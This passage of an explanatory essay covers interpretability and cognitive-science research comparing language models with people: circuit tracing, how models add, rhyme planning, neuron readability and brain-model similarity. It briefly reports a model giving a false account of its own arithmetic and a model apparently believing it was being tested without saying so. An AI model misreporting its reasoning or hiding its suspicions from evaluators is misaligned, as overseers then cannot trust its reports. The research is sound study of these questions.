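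Marks and colleagues write that, in their experience, the persona theory did not become a weaker predictor as post-training grew during 2025. They proposed the theory themselves, and they didn't report a measurement to support this impression. They suggest that the theory could become less accurate if developers train models on tasks unlike anything a human character does, such as interpreting data from industrial sensors or directly running equipment in hundreds of factories. New models also learn from text about earlier AI assistants, so future assistants could remain recognisable characters while having less and less in common with people.

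### How to tell a very able persona from something else

One way to test whether a system has stopped being a persona is to see whether its character still affects what it does when the work is difficult and the reward is high. Superhuman ability or cheating would be less informative and would not be enough to show that it has stopped, because a character can be a better mathematician than anyone alive, and plenty of human characters cheat.

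Researchers could train two copies of a model to have different characters, one cautious and one bold, and then give both the same heavy reinforcement learning. If the system still acts as a persona, the cautious copy should take fewer risks than the bold one, even on long, unfamiliar tasks. If the copies talk differently but make the same decisions, character now affects only their style. However, the training might instead have made both characters bold, because it rewards both copies for the same results. To check this, researchers could strengthen the model's internal features for caution and see whether its decisions change.

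Researchers could also ask the model to play several unrelated characters, or to continue documents that have no assistant in them. A goal that belongs to the Assistant should mostly disappear in these tests, apart from some leakage like the biased coin flips described earlier. If every character steered events towards the same result, even those with good reason to oppose it, the goal would probably belong to something other than a persona.

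Researchers could test a model's written reasoning by replacing it with a plain-English paraphrase and letting the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the odd wording was probably just a habit. If it failed even though the paraphrase kept everything a human reader could find in the original, the original must have carried information that people can't read. In that case, the Assistant might still have a human-like character, but its reasoning would no longer be the kind that psychologists study.

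## Do language models compute answers the way people do?

A model's written reasoning shows only part of how it reaches an answer, because the network also does a long calculation for each token that never appears in the text. Marr's two adding machines gave the same answers by different procedures, and a model that answers like a person might also use a quite different procedure. It is hard to check which procedure a brain uses, but researchers can record every number inside a model and change any of them.

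### How researchers trace a computation

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, reached some of its answers. A language model like Haiku processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and many neurons, which each output one number, process the information at each token.

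Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network, much like a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the neurons' combined output using 30 million features. They label each feature by looking at the text on which it is active. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer. They then drop the weak connections and group similar features to produce a diagram of the steps. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer model as well.

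The diagram describes the second network, an imperfect copy of Claude, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen features in Claude and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

For example, Claude correctly continues "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from the same question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Claude's answers would not have changed in this way if it had only memorised a sentence. But the diagram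 also contains a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using both the two-step method and a shortcut.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a circuit in a model's own neurons that goes from a city to its state to that state's capital. The circuit was found without training a second network to interpret the model, so the intermediate step of identifying the state is less likely to be a product of the interpretation tool.

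### How Claude added 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding 3, 5 and 1. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku splits the problem differently. One set of features responds to a number near 36 and another near 60, and estimates that the sum is near 92. In parallel, other features respond to one number ending in 6 and the other in 9, and determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

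Like most adults, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits. But it doesn't carry, because the estimate already determines the tens digit. This works as long as the estimate is close enough. If the estimate were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 rather than 95.

A child who forgets to carry also gets 85, but the two methods should produce different errors over many sums. Forgetting to carry always makes the answer too small, and it can't happen in 32 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. A bad estimate could make the answer ten too large or ten too small, whether or not the sum involves carrying.

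The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the calculation in this conversation too and found the same features as before, so the reply was false. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its explanation imitates the ones people write, but it adds using a method it developed in training to produce the right number.

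The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helps the model predict that an observation which began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes will end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, a sum few people do when they read a bibliography. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

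### Adding by turning a clock

Other studies describe addition inside models as a kind of rotation, as on a clock face. To find the time three hours after 11 o'clock, one can add the angles of 11 and 3, which are 330° and 90° clockwise from the top. The total of 420° is a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

A network can store a position on the clock as two numbers, the height above the centre (the cosine of the angle) and the distance to the right (the sine). For 11 these are about 0.87 and −0.5, and for 3 they are 0 and 1. Two standard formulas then give the position of the sum:

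cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The height is 0.87 × 0 − (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and the distance to the right is −0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87, which is the position of 2. The calculation involved no counting or carrying.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found this method in a small network that they had trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. They had not taught it any trigonometry. Neighbouring answers are very close together on a clock with so many hours, so the network used several clocks that ran at different speeds. On each clock, it scored every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, then it added up each answer's scores from all the clocks.

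The right answer scores 1 on every clock. On a clock that moves one position per hour, the answer next to it scores 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from 1. On a clock that moves 40 positions per hour, the same neighbour scores about −0.61. When the scores from both clocks are added, the right answer gets 2 and its neighbour gets about 0.39.

Even networks trained on the same small problem don't always learn the same procedure. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that modest changes to the network's design could produce a different method, which they called the pizza algorithm.

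Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three ordinary language models store a number as a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The position around the coil works like a clock, and the position along it grows with the number. The helix has clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. For 36 + 59, the ten-hour clock adds 216° and 324° to get 540°, which is the same position as 180° and represents 5. The hundred-hour clock adds 129.6° and 212.4° to get 342°, which represents 95. If a model reads the hundred-hour clock only roughly, it gets an exact last digit and an approximate total, as Claude did.

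A helix for the sum takes nine numbers to describe, two for each clock and one for the length. At some layers, this helix described the models' internal state just before the answer better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider this compelling evidence that the models add by rotation. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because a model could look up a memorised sum and still store the result on a helix.

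Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. In their account, many neurons each follow a rough rule, and the model outputs the answer with the most combined support. They classify one neuron as responding to results between 4 and 6, and to the digit pattern 005. It strongly promotes the tokens "5", "05" and "005", but also unrelated numbers such as 948 and 891. It helps only because other neurons promote different wrong numbers.

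These accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to the position on a ten-hour clock would seem to follow a rule about last digits, and one that responds to the position along the helix would seem to follow a rule about size. Whichever account is right, none of these models used the school method when it had to answer at once. A model that writes out its working can still carry digits, as a child does.

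### Rhymes, languages and familiar steps

Claude writes poetry in a more recognisable way. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise and look for a rhyme when it reached the end of the line, since a language model produces one token at a time.

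When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line that led up to "habit". When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" as Claude wrote 25 other poems, it ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time and often changed the whole line to fit. Inserting the features at any later token did not change the ending.

People who write verse often choose the rhyme first too. Claude can't have copied this habit directly, because the poems it learned from contain only the finished lines. More likely, it developed the habit because writing a sensible line towards a known ending is easier than finding a rhyme at the last moment. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so Claude may sometimes improvise, or the method may have missed some of the plans.

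Claude also uses many of the same concepts in different languages. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each case, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while other features tracked the language. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. This required an intervention about six times as strong as the features' normal activity.

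Many psychologists think that bilingual people also store most meanings once and connect them to words in each language. Both people and models could have developed this arrangement because it is an efficient way to handle several languages. Claude's languages don't share everything, since its first and last layers are mostly language-specific and English is the default for its output. But Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts. If that trend continues, more capable models will be more like bilingual people in this respect.

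### Do models differ by doing many things at once?

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue that models understand things in several senses. A model can connect different forms of the same idea, keep track of facts, and sometimes find a compact rule that replaces many memorised cases. But Beckmann and Queloz think models differ from people because they use many different mechanisms in parallel. For example, Claude reaches the answer "Austin" by two routes, and it calculates the size and last digit of a sum separately.

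There is good reason to expect a language model to combine several methods for the same task. A single simple rule is valuable to people because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. A network can apply thousands of neurons to a token at the same time, and ordinary training lets it keep a shortcut after it finds a better method, if both improve its predictions.

But people also mix strategies. In 1987 the psychologist Robert Siegler published a study of how young children add. Their average response times suggested that they always counted up from the larger number, so for 3 + 6 they would start at 6 and count three more. When he asked them after each problem how they had solved it, they reported doing this only about a third of the time. Otherwise they remembered the answer, counted from one, broke the problem into easier parts or guessed.

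Those children mostly used one strategy per problem, but people also seem to have separate systems for rough and exact arithmetic. In 1991 Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer tell that 2 + 2 = 5 was wrong, yet immediately rejected 2 + 2 = 9. Healthy adults reject a wildly wrong sum faster than a nearly right one, which suggests that they make a rough estimate alongside the exact calculation, much as Claude does when it adds 36 and 59.

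Beckmann and Queloz's contrast is therefore weaker than it appears. It partly compares the method people know they are using with the hidden workings of a model, and most of what a brain does is also hidden and parallel. Models may have a similar division between processing they can report and processing they can't. In July 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team published a paper on what it calls a global workspace, a term from a theory of human consciousness. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the team's work, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing.

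People misreport their reasoning too. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, so an outside observer could explain it equally well. Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 is likewise a common account of how people add, which an observer could also have given.

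People and models give wrong reports of their own reasoning in different situations. People usually describe a calculation like 36 + 59 fairly accurately, because they work through it in steps that they notice, but Claude gave a false account of how it did this kind of sum. Findings about when to trust people's explanations may therefore be a poor guide to when to trust a model's.

### Human-like parts may be easier to find

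The examples of planning and two-step reasoning come from the cases where tracing worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". A researcher can easily label a feature for Texas, but might mistake a feature that tracks a statistical pattern for which people have no concept for noise and leave it out of the diagram.

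The effect could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of a model's mechanisms are human-like, and that researchers recognise 80% of those and 10% of the others. They will have identified 24% of the mechanisms, 16% that are human-like and 8% that are not. Two thirds of the mechanisms they have identified will therefore be human-like, compared with a fifth of those in the whole model.

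Researchers can also see structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran so many comparisons that some gave positive results by chance. Méloux and colleagues note that several popular interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random settings. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and report how uncertain it is.

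The tools' bias towards familiar concepts affects estimates of how much of a model is human-like more than it affects individual findings. Inserting "rabbit" at the line break changes the rest of the line, even if such plans are rare. The strange method of addition deserves extra weight because researchers found it despite the bias. But arithmetic has an exact structure that people understand well, so they could recognise an unfamiliar method. An equally strange way of judging whether a person is trustworthy would be much harder to spot.

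### Are single neurons readable?

One way to reduce the bias is to choose parts of a network at random and measure what fraction of them people can understand. Until recently, that fraction was low for neurons. In 2023, a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

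In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this theory was mostly wrong. A famous neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape that both have. Other neurons seem to have grown from one meaning into related ones. One in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

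Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, because the two can have different meanings. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A closer comparison appears in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, the same model as in 2023, though the tools have changed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition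 of a single-meaning neuron is too loose.

Later work gives Cammarata some support. In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

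*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, concludes that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. It reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, a result that testingthewaters (2026) summarises in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. In the same post, testingthewaters notes that much of the purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in new situations. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

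If most neurons are readable, the unrecognised part of a model may be smaller than the selection problem suggests. But a procedure built from readable features can still differ from the ones people use. Every feature in Claude's addition has a simple description, such as "ends in 9", but schools don't teach the method as a whole. Cammarata also describes a neuron for the righteous feeling that a cheap purchase turned out better than the expensive alternative. Anyone can understand that idea, but people probably don't have a separate unit of thought for it.

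### Why a full account has proved hard

Understanding a model's parts is also not enough to understand how they combine. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that detects pointed objects. It could have a quite different role when a neuron for socks is also active, even a role in a plan to take over the world. The number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of neurons.

Maps of features also leave things out. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq estimated how well a model predicts text when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activity at one layer. The model typically did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole computation requires such replacements at many layers, which could make its predictions even worse. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability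 Techniques* reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and that a feature for "God" could also be active on text with no logical connection to religion.

Lindsey and colleagues' method also takes the model's attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. In the French version of the question about "small", the step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work mainly by changing where the model attends, so the diagram doesn't show how that step happens. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, suggesting that a large part of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

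Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have since turned to less ambitious goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by DeepMind's team in December 2025, describes a move from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had shifted from seeking a complete account of models' mechanisms to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much better than earlier Claude models.

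One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. The reward was higher when the rebuilt pattern was closer to the original. Researchers used this method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported the finding.

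The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not descriptions that are true or easy to understand, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. They may also make a model seem more human than it is, because they have to describe its activity in words that people invented for their own thoughts. Even a correct description of a model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't explain how the model arrived at that suspicion.

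## Do models and brains represent the world in similar ways?

Two systems can calculate differently and still divide the world into the same categories. Claude, for example, doesn't add the way schools teach, but it represents the same numbers. If models and people treat broadly the same things as alike, human concepts would be a fair guide to what a model can tell apart, even when its procedures are strange. Researchers test this by comparing the internal activity of models with that of other models, with people's judgements and with brain recordings.

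### How to compare a model with a brain

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by how similar the items in a set are to one another in each system. This avoids having to match a brain's neurons with a model's units one by one, which nobody can do. Suppose a person rates how different things are from 0 to 10, and gives 2 to cat and dog, 8 to dog and car, and 9 to cat and car. In a model, the distances between the activity patterns for the same pairs are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. The scales differ, but both lists put the pairs in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, the highest possible.

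A program that only compares spelling would do badly. "Cat" and "car" differ by one letter and the other two pairs differ by three, so its list is 3, 3 and 1, and the correlation with the person's list is −0.87. Researchers can use brain recordings instead of ratings. They also use far more items, and a hundred items give 4,950 pairs.

An encoding model instead predicts brain activity from a language model's activity. Volunteers read or hear a text in a scanner, and the language model processes the same text. For each small region of the brain, researchers fit a weighted sum of the model's internal activity that reproduces the recorded response. They then test it on text that they didn't use for the fitting. One common score is

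R² = 1 − (error of the encoding model) / (error of always guessing the average)

If the squared errors are 8 and 10, the score is 0.2. Other studies use a correlation. Because recordings are noisy, these studies often divide the correlation by how well other people's brain activity predicts the same person's. A correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.5 if the correlation using other people's brain activity is only 0.4.

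Fitting an encoding model gives weight to the parts of the language model's activity that help predict brain responses, and little or none to the rest. A high score therefore shows that the language model contains information about how the brain will respond, but the language model and the brain may still be organised quite differently.

### Why representations might converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same objects, so a network that learns enough from either should be able to infer what the objects are like.

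They expect this partly because few representations can serve many tasks at once, so networks that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Some common training methods place two things close together when they occur together more often than chance would suggest, as measured by log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]. If bread and butter each appear in 1% of scenes, they would appear together in 0.01% of scenes by chance. If they appear together in 0.5%, the ratio inside the logarithm is 50. A photographer and a writer who faithfully recorded the same scenes would produce the same ratio, so a network trained on either record should place bread and butter equally close. The argument requires exactly one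 picture and one description for each event, but real captions leave a lot out. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech.

In 2021, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth put forward the natural abstraction hypothesis, which makes a similar prediction for minds in general. The air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone in the next room needs to know little more about it than its temperature and pressure. If most of the world can be summarised like this, very different systems should settle on much the same summaries. This matters for AI safety because developers could more easily give an AI a goal such as protecting people's wellbeing if it already had a concept of wellbeing like ours.

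To test for convergence, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of those ten images whose captions are among the ten captions. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether that is a strong match with some noise or a poor match.

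The models may agree because they learned from human records, since people chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to build systems that resemble people. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, so the concepts it developed are clearer evidence that a shared task can be enough to produce similar representations, although chess is a very narrow domain.

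### How far the convergence goes

Larger models can look more alike by chance. They have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs to choose from, and two 60-layer models have 3,600. Wider layers also inflate some measures of similarity.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images. Any similarity that remained had to be due to chance. If s is the score with the correct captions and τ is a high score for shuffled data, the corrected score is (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. For example, if s is 0.3 and τ is 0.2, the corrected score is 0.125.

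After the correction, the correlation between language ability and a standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best of many layers can remove the trend, so the overall layouts might still be converging.

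Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million images and captions, and the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest thing to a car may be any other car. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the size of the collection doesn't explain the fall. Agreement between images and text stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten.

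Even with detailed captions of up to 500 words, representational similarity between vision and language models was only 51–58% of the similarity between different vision models. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

It is also unclear whether the match will keep growing. Koepke and colleagues found that it levelled off for recent models that do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this to the short, noisy captions from Wikipedia. When they used careful captions written by people, the match rose with scores on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.66). The match was above 0.3 for the best pairs of vision and language models, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same kind. But it was not significantly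 related to skill at maths. Much of the recent progress in AI has been in mathematics and coding, so more capable models need not become more alike in this sense.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612, and concludes that much of the similarity comes from their shared design. The choice of measure weakens this evidence, because Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates its scores. In tests against brain data, untrained models also scored higher than trained ones on this measure, and random text scored about as highly as real text.

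### People's judgements of objects

To compare models with people, Changde Du and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models, and multimodal models that also take images, to pick the odd one out of three objects. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they worked out 66 dimensions that predicted the models' choices. Many were easy to interpret, such as whether something is an animal or food, and resembled the dimensions behind people's choices. The dimensions also matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places.

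This is good evidence that the models organise everyday objects much as people do, but it doesn't show why. People's writing about animals and food reveals how they group them, so the models may have copied the grouping from text. We can't infer from this result how a system that learned from sensors alone would group objects.

Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) looked at finer distinctions, using items that people had sorted and rated in classic psychology experiments. Language models put the items into roughly the same categories as people did, but they were much worse at capturing which members of a category people consider typical. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

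Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between compression and detail. A system that stores just "bird" for both animals saves space but loses the fact that only one can fly. By their measure, which adds the space needed to store the categories to the detail lost, the models' categories were more efficient than people's. People's categories may score worse because people use them for more than storage, such as guessing how an unfamiliar animal will behave. But the study used single words, and a model may represent a penguin in more detail when it reads a whole story about one.

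Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern for images and text, with more agreement on broad categories than within them. So evidence that models and people share a concept such as "bird" shouldn't make us confident that they would treat a borderline case the same way.

### Language models and the language network

Most comparisons with the brain concern the language network, a set of regions, usually on the left side, that respond to language and hardly at all to music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to these regions can lose much of their language but still do mathematics. Language models are the best available models of this network, according to the review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). It describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT-based encoding model to choose sentences that should strongly excite or suppress the network, and the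 sentences did so in new volunteers.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if models and brains are converging on the same picture of reality, larger models should match brains better. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight models, which had from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It compared the models with five sets of brain recordings at 34 points in training. When the comparison used the same number of units from each model, size didn't reliably predict how well a model matched the recordings.

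The match between the models and the brain's language network rose sharply early in training, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, and then stayed flat or declined until training ended at 300 billion. It followed the models' grasp of grammar much more closely than their world knowledge or common sense, which kept improving after the match had peaked.

Other results fit this account. During training, language models also come to predict activity in the left side of the brain better than in the right. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) found that this asymmetry appeared as a model began to write well-formed prose, between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training, and did not follow the model's skill at maths or common-sense questions. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted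 brain activity about as well as larger ones.

What models learn later may correspond to brain activity outside the language network. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorted a model's features into 270 groups by the tasks that activated them. These groups predicted people's brain responses to stories better than ordinary model representations did, most strongly in association cortex, which combines information from many parts of the brain. The resemblance may therefore extend beyond grammar, but there is much less evidence for this than for the match with the language network.

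### Simpler explanations of the brain match

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, argue that researchers have read too much into encoding scores. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, yet several studies put sentences from the same passage in both the training and the test data. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only which scans were close together and no information about the words. When the data were split as in those studies, it predicted the scans better than GPT-2 XL and accounted for about 82% and 63% of what that model explained in two experiments.

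When whole passages were kept out of the training data, most of the trained model's score could be accounted for by the length of each sentence, its position in the passage and a list of numbers for each word that stayed the same in every context. The model's use of context added only a little. For an untrained version of the model, sentence length and position accounted for its entire score.

AlKhamissi and colleagues avoided the first problem by testing on entirely new topics or stories. In one dataset, this halved the trained models' scores. Untrained models still did about half as well as trained ones, so a good part of the match can't come from what the models learned. Testing on new topics doesn't remove the effects of length and position, which work the same way in any topic.

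*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used a stricter test, which required models to beat controls such as shuffled words and random features, and to reproduce relationships between brain areas. None of 146 comparisons passed. In one of the three main datasets, however, even one person's brain activity failed a similar test against another's, so the models' failure on that dataset is weak evidence about how similar they are to brains.

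However, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that models trained to stop matching brain recordings did worse on language tests. This suggests that the match involves something models need to understand language. But models also need word meanings, so the finding is compatible with Feghhi and colleagues' explanation. The brain data give good evidence that models and brains both respond to words and sentence structure, but little evidence that they process them in the same way.

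### Better predictors, worse models of readers

People read unexpected words more slowly. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the word's probability given the preceding text. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Language models estimate these probabilities, so one might expect the models that predict text best to also predict reading times best.

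In 2023, however, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that across several families of language models, the larger ones predicted text better but fitted human reading times worse. The mismatch was especially clear for names. A large model trained on many mentions of an obscure politician can easily predict the surname, while most readers slow down at it. In a follow-up the same year, they found that the fit was best after about 2 billion tokens of training and then got worse. In later work with Shisen Yue, they traced much of the mismatch to rare words, which larger models learn to predict far better than people can.

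AlKhamissi and colleagues found a similar turning point with reading times from 180 people. Until about 2 billion tokens of training, models that matched reading times better also matched brains better. After that the relationship weakened, and in larger models it became negative. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) also concludes that current models don't reliably predict reading times.

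This is a clear case in which models become more like people as they grow more capable, and then less like them. The likeness declines because models remember far more text than any reader does, which doesn't show that they understand sentences in an alien way. Anyone who wanted to simulate a reader could use a smaller model or train one on less text. But it would have been wrong to assume that a better model of language would also be a better model of people.

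### The same representation can serve different ends

Even if two systems' representations match perfectly, the systems can act differently. Suppose both describe every action by how much it benefits their owner and how much it harms other people. Action A scores 5 for benefit and 4 for harm, and action B scores 3 and 0. The first system subtracts harm from benefit, so it rates A at 1 and B at 3 and chooses B. The second ignores harm and chooses A. Representational similarity analysis would still give the two a perfect score, because they describe the actions identically.

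*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism of the Platonic hypothesis. A pattern that correlates with something in the world may not represent that thing for the system, so researchers also need to study what the pattern does in the system as a whole. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models resembled each other most in the layers before they reached a decision, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Evidently, models can encode a question similarly without sharing a method for solving it.

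Some evidence suggests that different models use representations in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each of many words, the change in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that would line up the directions of these changes in one model with those in another. Because a rotation preserves lengths and angles, it can line them up only if they are arranged in nearly the same shape in both models.

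Researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's representation of a photo of a dog. The second model then identified the animal in the photo as an elephant. The researchers had found the rotation without using either word. The method also worked with image classifiers trained without text, though people had chosen the thousand categories used to train them. So different models can share the link between a concept and its name. The experiments didn't involve brains or test whether models share goals or longer chains of reasoning.

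### Do human-like representations help a system learn human values?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, propose that an AI needs human-like representations to learn human values, although these alone wouldn't be enough. To test this, they simulated 100 actions, each with a moral score between −3 and 3. Saving a life might score 3, walking a neighbour's dog 1 and stealing a wallet −2. In each round, an agent chose one action from a set of ten and received a reward close to that action's score.

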